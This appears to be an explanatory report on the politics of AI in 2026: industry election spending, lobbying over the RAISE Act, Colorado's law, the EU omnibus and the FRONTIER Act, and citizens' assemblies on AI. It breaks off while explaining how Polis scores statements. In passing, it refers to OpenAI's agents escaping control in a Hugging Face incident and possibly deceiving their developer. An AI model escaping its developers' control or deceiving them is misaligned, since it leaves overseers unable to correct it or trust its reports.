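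Trump won South Carolina by 18 points in 2024 and Graham lost it by about four, a shift of some 22 points toward the Democrats. Nationally, Trump won by 1.5 points in 2024, and Democrats led House races by 10 points in an October poll by The New York Times and Siena, a shift of about 11 or 12 points. By this rough comparison, about half of the change in South Carolina was part of the national trend. The other half would have to come from the feud, the candidates and data centers combined. Write-in votes alone can't explain the loss, because Andrews won a majority.

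The result also doesn't show that the AI money defeated Graham. The groups entered the race because she was in trouble, so their spending would have coincided with a poor result even if every ad had helped her a little.

### The retreat from contested races

South Carolina was an exception. As of late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election, about $2.3 million (31%) of it in competitive races. It still had $34 million in the bank.

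The Intercept concluded that the industry pulled back once it saw how unpopular AI and data centers were. Leading the Future says it chose primaries because spending there does more to make candidates known and to shape their views on AI. A review of 49 field experiments by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) supports this explanation. It found that campaign contact and advertising had, on average, no persuasive effect in general elections, but could have one in primaries and ballot measures. In a primary, all the candidates belong to the same party, so voters can't use party to choose between them and can learn more from an ad.

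Public First was on the popular side of the issue but spent nothing on general elections until the last days of October, which also suggests that unpopularity was not the only reason for holding back. Still, Leading the Future kept a large reserve for the fall but left most of it unspent while industry-friendly candidates lost many close races. Fear of damaging those candidates would explain this better than the research would, although the group also says it intends to spend again in 2028.

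The industry also moved some of its money into less visible spending. Newspim, citing American reports, describes a campaign of about $7 million by the nonprofit Build American AI to promote data centers in Ohio, Kansas and Wisconsin, and says the group had about $50 million available. The Intercept's 5% would not include these ads because they promoted an industry rather than a candidate.

Big money did not lose everywhere. In California, Google co-founder Sergey Brin and other wealthy opponents of a tax on billionaires outspent its supporters by 250 to 1, The Straits Times reports, and the measure appeared headed for defeat on election night. Voters who were angry enough at the technology industry to ban data centers did not always vote against the industry's owners.

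### Whether AI caused the Democratic victory

Democrats had strong advantages apart from AI. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and only 38% of voters in early exit polls approved of Trump. Consumer prices had risen 3.7% in a year, the war with Iran had pushed up the price of gasoline, and about two thirds of voters in the AP Voter Poll said that Trump's policies had fueled inflation. About four in ten said they were voting to oppose him, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). In its exit-poll analysis, CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump and attributed the result to the economy, tariffs, immigration enforcement and the war.

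People who opposed data centers or called AI a major factor were more likely to vote for Democrats. But Democrats were already more worried about AI, so this pattern would appear even if AI had changed no one's vote.

Opinion about which party to trust on AI changed during the campaign. In mid-September, voters in the Times/Siena poll trusted Republicans more on AI, by 42% to 40%, and it was the only issue tested on which Democrats were behind. By mid-October, Democrats led on AI by at least eight points, according to Financial Express' *Democrats gain ground ahead of midterms*. Democratic ads may have caused the shift, but voters who choose a party for other reasons often come to prefer it on other issues too.

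In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made opposition to data centers the centerpiece of his campaign and beat Senator Jon Husted, even though the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million against Brown. During the summer, the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had written in a memo that data centers were "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck". The memo deserves some weight because parties rarely blame their troubles on an industry they support. But it also warned that politicians across the country would take notice if Husted lost and data centers got the blame. That gave the industry a reason to help Husted, and the committee may have exaggerated to get the help.

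In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott after promising a moratorium on data centers. She might have won on almost any platform, since Abbott had announced a halt himself and Republicans lost nearly every statewide race that day, including a Senate race in which Musk had spent $205 million.

Wisconsin's election for governor is the hardest to reconcile with the view that data centers decided these elections. In the Democratic primary, Francesca Hong campaigned hard against data centers and lost to David Crowley, who would allow them if they used green energy and union labor. The Republican, Tom Tiffany, then attacked his opponent as "Data Center David Crowley", but Crowley won. Being a Democrat apparently helped him more than his position on data centers hurt him.

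Some arithmetic shows how large AI's effect could have been. A voter who switches from the Republican to the Democrat changes the margin by two votes, since one side loses a vote and the other gains it. If AI had led 1% of voters to switch, roughly the highest share that named it as their top issue, the margin would have moved by 2 points. If a tenth of the 23% who called it crucial had switched, the margin would have moved by 4.6 points. The tenth is a guess, but either shift is enough to decide a close race and too small to create a 10-point national lead.

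Polls could also understate AI's influence, because some voters influenced by it may name a related issue instead. Data centers accounted for roughly 40% of the growth in American electricity demand in 2025, according to GZERO Media, and electricity prices rose 6.9% that year. A voter who blames a data center for her power bill may tell a pollster that she cares most about the cost of living, and one who thinks technology billionaires have bought the president may answer "corruption". But most people who say prices matter most are presumably thinking of food, rent and gasoline.

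A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with Democrats who did not, in districts that voted similarly in 2024. If the first group gained several points more, AI would probably be the reason. Until someone does this, claims that AI decided the election rest largely on the word of people who run groups that campaign on the issue, such as Brad Carson and Shaunna Thomas, the founder of Guardrails Alliance.

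### AI money on both sides

Both large networks got most of their known money from people and companies with a stake in AI. Leading the Future's biggest donors included Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI, and OpenAI's president. Public First's largest donor was Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor. In the Bores race, supporters of the two rival companies spent over $21 million on a primary in a single district.

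Anthropic reportedly donated to Public First on the condition that the money not be spent on elections. The condition matters less than it seems because money for staff and research frees other donations for campaign ads. Anthropic may sincerely believe in stricter rules, and transparency requirements would apply to it too. But strict rules tend to favor large companies, so supporting them may also serve its interests.

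The networks disagree mainly about whether states may regulate AI and how much companies must disclose. Bloomberg describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI". Voters who wanted stricter rules had a well-funded group on their side in 2026, but neither network backed those who wanted companies to stop building AGI.

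## How companies and the public compete over legislation

AI companies and their investors spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 elections, and they also try to shape laws between elections, when fewer voters are watching. They have helped weaken laws in New York, Colorado and the European Union. They have not persuaded Congress to override state AI laws, which was the top priority for many of them.

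### How companies influence laws

Companies must report their US federal lobbying every quarter. For 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic about $3 million each. For 2024, OpenAI had reported $1.8 million and Anthropic $0.7 million. These totals cover every subject a company lobbies on but leave out most advertising aimed at the public. In October 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups critical of corporate lobbying, added up the entries in the EU's transparency register. They found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying, up from €113 million in 2023. It employed the equivalent of 890 full-time lobbyists, more than the 720 members of the European Parliament.

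Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. The side defending existing policy had a much bigger advantage. This helps AI companies when they oppose a new safety law but hurts them when they want Congress to override existing state laws.

Lobbyists also offer expertise. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff (2006) argued that lobbyists seldom convert opponents and mostly help legislators who already agree with them by doing research and drafting that busy staff have no time for. AI companies give technical advice too. In 2022, OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 should not automatically count as high-risk, according to documents obtained by Time. The final AI Act did not automatically classify such systems as high-risk.

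Companies hire former officials partly for their contacts. Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen (2012) found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24% of their revenue when that senator left office. The lobbyists' expertise had not changed, so clients must have been paying for access. Lau and colleagues report that the chipmaker Nvidia sought Democratic lobbyists after Democrats won Congress in November 2026.

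Some companies threaten to leave a jurisdiction over proposed laws. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might withdraw from the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. A company would lose a great deal by leaving such a rich market, so legislators in large jurisdictions can usually pass laws despite such threats. Companies can also offer voluntary commitments and argue that these make a law unnecessary.

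### The ban on state AI laws

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Many large technology companies and investors supported the ban, although Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it too blunt. *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium* (Lima-Strong, 2025) reports that the ban's supporters later shortened it to five years and limited it to states seeking federal broadband grants. Surveys suggest that more Americans want the federal government than the states to lead on AI regulation, but this ban would have suspended state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

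On July 1, 2025, the Senate removed the ban from the budget bill by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, because the ban's supporters gave up once they saw they would lose, and even its main sponsor, Ted Cruz, voted to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, made the decisive change when she abandoned a compromise she had negotiated with Cruz. Republican governors, other state officials and consumer groups had campaigned against the ban, and many senators worried about child safety and copyright.

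Republican leaders then considered adding a ban to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, called the ban "a poison pill", and the bill passed without it.

President Trump tried next, with Executive Order 14365 of December 11, 2025. The order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it denied some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order also told other agencies to consider withholding grants. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said the administration would not target child safety laws. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, replied that "an executive order can't block states".

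DeSantis was mostly right. Six months later, states were increasingly regulating AI anyway, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

The administration had more success in Utah, where it only had to stop a bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who once worked at Google, proposed that large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in the Senate. Four months later, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a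 Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote. Defying the White House did not keep him from winning, though voters may have had other reasons to support him.

### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with a nearly unanimous vote in the state senate, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. The act would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In a poll cited in Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*, 84% of New Yorkers supported it. Most of them had probably not heard of the act until the pollster described it, so the poll shows wide approval but doesn't show how many people were following the bill.

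Governor Kathy Hochul had until December to decide whether to sign, and the companies concentrated on her. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta focused their New York lobbying on bills like this one. Route Fifty's *‘Little tech’ lobby starts campaign against AI regulation bills* (2025) reports that the American Innovators Network, a group aligned with the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, planned to spend at least six figures on advertising, lobbying and fieldwork. The group also texted New Yorkers urging them to oppose the act, according to The American Prospect.

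Hochul began negotiations by proposing to replace almost the whole text with that of SB 53, a weaker California law, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). The sponsors refused at first. In theory the legislature had the votes to override a veto, but New York legislators almost never do. The sponsors settled for strengthening her version, and Hochul signed the act in December on condition that the legislature pass the agreed changes in 2026. The table is based on City & State and Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

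| | As the legislature passed it | California's law | Final New York law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models | Yes | No | No |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| Who has the most duties | Developers spending over $100 million a year on computing | Developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers with revenue above $500 million |

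The companies won the most important point, since New York cannot use this law to stop a model's release. The maximum fine for a first violation is only 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. Because most of those duties apply only above a revenue threshold, a startup could spend billions of dollars from investors on training and avoid them until its revenue reached that level. The sponsors won the shorter deadline and a new state office that can write further rules and is funded by fees on developers.

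The definition of an incident matters as much as the deadline. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, counts losing control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury. Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI might not have had to report it under the New York law, unless its agents' behavior met a separate test for deceiving their developer.

Hochul said the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That is a fair complaint about a phrase like "unreasonable risk", but she removed the ban when she could have asked for a clearer one. A San Francisco Public Press article argues that the lobbyists failed to get a single national standard but got something almost as good in two matching state laws.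 Tech:NYC (2025), which represents the city's technology companies, welcomed the match. Public support probably helped the bill pass and may have made a veto harder, but few voters followed the negotiations that decided its contents.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which had little to do with AGI, required companies to take reasonable care to keep AI systems from discriminating in decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. A large employer that screened applicants with software would have had to assess the software for bias. Consumer groups and unions supported these duties, while technology companies wanted to narrow or repeal them. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with misgivings and asked the legislature to revise it.

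In August 2025, after talks between the two sides collapsed, legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department then sued to block it. In May 2026, before a court had ruled or the act had taken effect, Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying people and takes effect in January 2027. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, said the new law removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

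The postponement came months before Trump's order, so the lawsuits did not start the retreat, though they may have hurried the legislature. There is also little sign that the public was involved. The duty to assess hiring software for bias matters little to most people until they lose a job because of that bias, and even then they may not find out.

### The EU's digital omnibus

The EU's AI Act was due to impose new duties on companies for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and school admissions, from August 2, 2026. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November, the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a "digital omnibus", a package of changes to several digital laws. It pointed out that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. More than 120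 civil society groups objected to the package.

The Commission's own surveys show support for workplace rules. In one published in 2025, 84% of Europeans said AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. But the delay kept the principle of such rules and changed only their start date, so it was hard to rally public opposition.

The omnibus became law on July 27, 2026, six days before the duties would have begun, according to an article that month in the National Law Review. It gave most high-risk systems until December 2, 2027, a delay of 16 months, and those built into regulated products until August 2, 2028, a delay of 12 months. The executives had also wanted to postpone the duties for general-purpose models, which matter most for AGI, but those duties went ahead.

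Public attention did change another part of the law. In January 2026, newspapers around the world reported that people were using xAI's chatbot Grok to undress women and children in photographs. The Commission's proposal had contained no ban on such tools, but the final law prohibits AI-generated intimate imagery of people who have not consented.

### Why attention worked in some cases

Public attention probably affected the outcomes of the proposed ban on state laws and the EU's rule on intimate images. Both raised questions that people could answer without technical knowledge. A parent who has never heard of preemption can still object if Congress stops her state from protecting children from chatbots. In New York, Colorado and most of the omnibus, the companies were bargaining over definitions, deadlines and fines, so they had the advantages Culpepper describes in quiet politics.

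Public attention also worked through organized groups. The governors and state officials who fought the ban had their own powers to protect, and they could expect senators to take their calls. Without them, public disapproval might have had little effect.

### How legislators talk about AI

Legislators rarely speak about AI and work. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for AI-related terms, then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to identify the speeches about AI and work. On a sample of 538 speeches, its relevance classifications matched a human's 98% of the time. Only 5,317 speeches qualified, about one in 285, although the share was rising.

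Chueri and Törnberg then classified the speakers' proposed responses. Just over 55% involved investing in AI or helping companies and public services adopt it, 22% regulating or restricting it, 21% training workers, and 2% compensating people who lose out. Many parties spoke as if AI were coming anyway and the country needed to keep up, which is close to the belief in inevitability that Tristan Harris wants to break.

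The radical left was the main exception, describing AI as a threat to work in about nine of ten speeches that took a position. Social democrats described threats and opportunities about equally often. Like mainstream conservatives, the radical right mostly described AI as an opportunity, even though workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. That leaves many worried voters without a party that speaks for them on AI. Radical-right parties may be able to win more votes if they decide to oppose AI instead of praising it.

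Parties in government were also more favorable to AI than parties in opposition, after allowing for ideology and country. The study can't show whether taking office changes a party's views, but campaigners can't count on an opposition party keeping its tone once it governs.

These results do not measure support for slowing AGI. The speeches were about work, and a legislator who praises AI for hospitals may still vote to regulate the largest models. The data also end before the security breaches of summer 2026.

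### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, promising internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, and said he would name someone to oversee it.

The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no fine and can withdraw at any time. The accord also gives the government no new power to stop a dangerous model. However, the Federal Trade Commission might take action against a company that falsely claimed to be following it.

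Research on pollution suggests that such promises are more likely to be effective when companies fear regulation. John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett (2000) found that American companies cut toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, and argued that the companies were trying to head off stricter laws. If AI companies behave the same way, public pressure could improve their conduct without any new law, but the improvement might last only as long as the threat of one.

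### The companies' case for one national standard

Companies that operate everywhere have a reasonable complaint about conflicting state laws. Keith reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws that require a service to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information it can keep to do so. Schruers warned that some services might withdraw from states where compliance becomes too difficult, and that small businesses would suffer most. If 20 states each had different rules costing $1 million a year to follow, compliance would take 4% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.1% for one with $20 billion.

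The CCIA's own estimate of the cost is less persuasive. According to Broadband Breakfast, its chief economist calculated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But $561 billion of this, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the total depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

The complaint also applies less to safety laws for the largest models, which cover few companies and already resemble each other. The American Innovators Network claimed that the RAISE Act would crush startups, but even the original bill applied only to developers spending more than $100 million a year on computing. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, accepts that a federal law could bring consistency, but he wants Congress to match the strongest protections in state laws. Companies would then have a single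 standard, though a stricter one than many of them prefer.

The companies also say that legislators do not understand the technology. Many don't, and a badly written rule can require pointless paperwork or miss the real danger. But a legislature can hire people who understand it. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment until it stopped funding the office in 1995, and the companies will pay for New York's new office. Some of the legislators who wrote the bills also have technical training. Alex Bores, for example, has a master's degree in computer science. Legislators still need facts that only the companies have, which is a good reason to require audits and incident reports.

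### The FRONTIER Act and the new Congress

The main federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists six sponsors, three from each party. The bill places more duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Each group of developers in the table also has the duties of the groups above it.

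| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly independent audit |
| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Accept continuing assessment by an organization that the government licenses |

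The Commerce Secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An emergency order would last up to 45 days at first and 90 days once final. Renewal would require new evidence, and the developer could challenge the order in court. Officials would have an explicit legal power to stop a training run, with published limits that the improvised export controls of June 2026 lacked. Fines would reach $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order. A month-long violation could cost $30 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York. Loss of control would count as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

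Republican Erin Houchin, one of the sponsors, cited the escape of OpenAI's agents that same week as an example of what companies should have to disclose, according to a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The incident gave supporters a good argument for the bill but did not prompt it, because Obernolte and Trahan had already published a 269-page draft in June.

The companies stood to gain preemption of state laws, which the sponsors have reduced with each version. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze. The July bill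 instead barred new state duties on developers for outside audits, incident reporting and transparency about catastrophic risk. After the midterms, Trahan proposed floor preemption, which would let states keep any law more protective than the federal one.

Here organized opposition, followed by an election, clearly moved a bill away from what the industry wanted. But the change may make the bill harder to pass. Obernolte has not agreed to Trahan's new version, and she may go ahead without him, according to Lau and colleagues. Republicans who would have accepted federal safety rules in return for a single national standard now have less reason to vote for them. A floor could also cause new disputes, since it is unclear whether a state law with a shorter reporting deadline but smaller fines is "more protective".

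A filibuster can block even a very popular bill in the Senate, because ending one takes 60 votes. In September 2026 the House voted 417 to 3 to make state regulators consider charging large data centers the full cost of the grid upgrades they need. Senate Democrats then blocked the bill, which got only 57 votes, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). Democrats will need four Republican senators to pass an AI safety law in the new Congress, and about 11 Republicans in the Senate and 31 in the House to override a veto by President Trump.

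The National Law Review notes that Trump's administration has opposed binding safety rules and that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. It expects Congress to be much less likely to override state laws, which would leave the laws of California, New York and other states as the main American rules. Governors of both parties want states to keep the power to regulate AI. In November the National Governors Association proposed that Washington handle national and international risks while states govern how people and companies use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

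The new majority can get some information without passing a law. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, a shorter deadline than New York's. The companies can refuse for now, but refusing will be harder once the committees have subpoena power in January.

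## Citizens' assemblies and other structured public input

Legislators hear mostly from organized groups, and pollsters often ask people about subjects they have hardly thought about. A citizens' assembly can avoid both problems because its members are chosen by lottery and spend several days studying a question. AI companies have also run their own consultations, mostly online. These exercises have produced sensible ideas about how governments should use AI and how chatbots should behave. But none of the main ones asked participants whether companies should build AGI or gave them the final say on anything.

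### An assembly step by step

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how the organizers chose them and what they did.

The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 randomly selected addresses, and the organizers wrote to each person, asking them to fill in an online questionnaire about AI and say whether they could attend for four full days. Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 177 volunteered.

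The organizers then selected 40 volunteers to resemble the region's population, a method called stratified selection. They set targets for characteristics such as age, sex and education, and held a second lottery in which volunteers from underrepresented groups had a better chance of being chosen. When someone refused, they drew a replacement in the same way.

On the first day, a professor explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs, and two members of the Swiss parliament talked about regulation. On the second day, the participants heard more experts, then worked in small groups to list the issues that mattered most to them. They voted to narrow these to eight clusters. On the third day, they cut the eight to five and agreed on objectives for each. On the last day, they drafted proposals, debated them together and voted where they disagreed, while facilitators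 edited the text on a screen everyone could see.

The members wanted a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, and an independent body to audit ethical practice. EPFL counts 20 proposals, though its text lists 19. None deals directly with AGI. In the questionnaire, 63% of respondents had been very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, but the members came closest to addressing this in the preamble, where they asked for limits on how far AI systems can make decisions on their own.

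When a government commissions an assembly, it ends the process with an official response stating which recommendations it accepts and why. No government commissioned this one, so nobody was required to respond. The organizers describe the proposals as a "working basis" for future debate.

### Who volunteers, and what selection can correct

Only 2.5% of the people who received EPFL's letter volunteered, and they differed from those who only answered the questionnaire:

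| Stage | People | Went to university | At the right-wing end of the political scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered the questionnaire | 734 | 44.0% | 11.2% |
| Volunteered for four days | 177 | 49.2% | 6.8% |
| Took part | 40 | 37.5% | 8.1% |

Selection overcorrected the tilt toward graduates. It did less to correct the political imbalance, and the 8.1% represents only three of the 37 people who stated their position. If a centrist had replaced one of them, the share would have fallen to 5.4%.

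Stratified selection reliably corrects only the characteristics that organizers measure. Suppose they send 20,000 letters in a region where half the people are graduates and half trust the authorities, with 5,000 people in each combination. Graduates volunteer twice as often as others, and people who trust the authorities volunteer four times as often as people who don't:

| | Trust the authorities | Distrust the authorities |
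|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 200 volunteers (4%) | 50 volunteers (1%) |
| Non-graduates | 100 volunteers (2%) | 25 volunteers (0.5%) |

Two thirds of these 375 volunteers are graduates, and one fifth distrust the authorities. If the organizers draw 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates, the assembly will match the population on education. But only about 8 of the 40 will distrust the authorities, when 20 should. The organizers could fix this by asking about trust in the questionnaire. Even then, a distrustful person who gives up two weekends for an official project is probably not typical of the distrustful people who threw the letter away.

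Something like this happened at EPFL. The group was balanced on education and politics, but the organizers report that its members voted regularly and were strongly engaged in civic life, so it was not typical in that respect. For an assembly on AGI, the most important hidden difference might be how much members trust technology companies.

Targeted invitations, pay and practical support help organizers recruit a representative panel, but don't guarantee one. For a panel in 2024, Belgian organizers sent half their letters to less well-off people, paid each member €320, and offered child care and hotel rooms. About 7% of recipients replied, nearly three times EPFL's volunteer rate. But only 10 of the 60 members had no schooling beyond lower secondary, against a target of 13, as the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the European Union (2024) reports in *A Citizens’ View of Artificial Intelligence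 within the EU*.

### Belgium's panel of 60

The Belgian government held the panel while chairing meetings of EU ministers. It asked the members how they thought AI should develop in Europe, what risks and opportunities it brought, and what European politicians and companies should focus on over the next five years. The members agreed on nine messages. They wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, schools to teach people how AI works, and the EU to take the lead on global agreements. The members, who had been chosen by lottery, also wrote that a few companies, mostly outside Europe, had the power to decide the direction of AI development, and that these monopolies could endanger democracy. Tristan Harris and other campaigners make a similar argument.

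The questions took for granted that AI development would continue. Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the panel and concluded in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy* that it mainly built support for existing policy, which they think already serves large technology companies. Most of the more than 40 experts involved came from research, consulting and business, and none came from trade unions or critical campaign groups. When the members were more critical of AI than the organizers had expected, the organizers changed the speakers for the last weekend to "re-balance" the discussion. A moderator also cut off a member who asked why a session on AI in warfare had not mentioned Israel's use of it.

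The change of speakers is the most damaging of these findings, because it suggests that the organizers had a result in mind. Petit and Oleart are less convincing when they say that the members' conclusions largely matched the industry's interests. The members did call for more investment in European AI, but they also warned about monopolies and suggested a robot tax to pay for retraining, which few technology companies would have requested.

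The panel came too late to affect the EU's AI Act, since negotiators had agreed on the law two months before the members first met. According to Wetherall-Grujić's *How Belgium is Giving Citizens a Say on AI* (2024), the organizers never intended the panel to feed directly into legislation, but hoped it would influence the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which national leaders adopted in June 2024. The EU Belgian Presidency's press release, *Citizens’ panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, acknowledged that some distance remained between citizens' concerns and the content of the AI Act. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, said the members' vision would inform Belgian and European policy. AGE Platform Europe's *AGE joined citizen debate on artificial intelligence at the BEEU final event* reports that a vice-president of the European Commission used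 one of the panel's own phrases at the closing event, saying that AI should "leave no one behind", but none of this evidence shows that the panel changed a policy.

### Snohomish County's assembly of 29

Snohomish County, north of Seattle, asked its residents the narrower question of how the county government should use AI. Cascade PBS's *The Newsfeed* (2026) says the idea came partly from its own reporting with the radio station KNKX on city officials who had used ChatGPT at work. The county council voted 3 to 1 in July 2025 to hold an assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026).

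The organizers mailed 15,000 letters. They also delivered about 250 by hand to social service organizations and care providers, to reach people without permanent addresses, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* reports that 40 residents began work in May 2026, while KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) puts the number of members at 29. The members received $500 each for three weekends of work on the county's behalf. Barrett and Greene put the county's population at over 870,000.

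Thirty-five recommendations reached the 80% support needed to pass. Members wanted staff to disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails, humans to make all final decisions, and residents to have legal recourse if their data leaks. They also proposed an oversight board of independent experts, residents and county employees. With a threshold this high, a few people can block a popular idea. A recommendation that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments or types of job failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, 23 supported it, and one more vote would have passed it.

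Some members wanted to discuss more than the county had asked about. One of them, Jessica Rhodes, complained that facilitators kept steering the group away from the environmental effects of data centers. She and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to add them to the final report as an appendix. The organizers' position was defensible, because time was limited and the county controls its own software more directly than it controls the AI industry. But a local assembly that tried to take up AGI could run into the same dispute.

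The council had agreed in advance to receive and respond to the recommendations. HeraldNet expected it to hold hearings and then explain which recommendations it would or would not carry out. The members presented their report on July 8, and the council recognized their work (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI*). Two council members who had sponsored the project were due to speak about its lessons on November 2 (New America, *Assembling in the Age of AI*). By then, the council had apparently not turned any of the recommendations into law. It could still do so, and it has the power to carry out most of them because they concern its own staff and software.

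### A standing assembly for the United Kingdom

The Swiss, Belgian and American assemblies disbanded after reporting. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly that would give the British public a continuing role in decisions about AI. It would have its own budget and choose its members by random sampling.

The proposal came from a one-day event that the university held for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. They considered how the Scottish and UK governments should carry out their plans for AI, and also called for long-term funding of computing and stricter conditions on companies' access to health data. Because the event was a meeting of stakeholders rather than a citizens' assembly, it doesn't show that a random group of British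 people would want a standing assembly. The university cites a 2025 Ada Lovelace Institute survey in which 60% of UK adults felt they had no meaningful input into government decisions about AI.

For now this is only a recommendation, and the governing Labour party has been wary of citizens' assemblies. Wetherall-Grujić reports that before Labour took office, it said it would introduce them and then changed its mind, partly because critics said the assemblies would take power away from elected representatives.

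### How Polis finds agreement

A conventional assembly can include only as many people as can talk to each other. Polis, a free online tool, can handle thousands. It became famous when the Taiwanese government used it to discuss rules for Uber. Participants see short statements one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements for others to vote on but can't reply to anyone, which prevents most arguments.

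The software turns each person's votes into a row of numbers, with 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. It then uses principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to place everyone on a flat map, with people who vote alike close together. It divides the people on the map into groups, usually between two and five. The groups come only from the votes, so nobody has to state a party or religion.

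Polis then scores each statement by how well it does in every group. With two groups, the formula is

score = (A₁ + 1) ÷ (N₁ + 2) × (A₂ + 1) ÷ (N₂ + 2),

where A is the number of people in a group who agreed with the statement and N is the number who voted on it, including those who passed. With more groups, the software multiplies by one more fraction for each. The added 1 and 2 stop a statement from getting a perfect score on very few votes. If only one person in a group has voted and she agreed, the group's fraction is two thirds.

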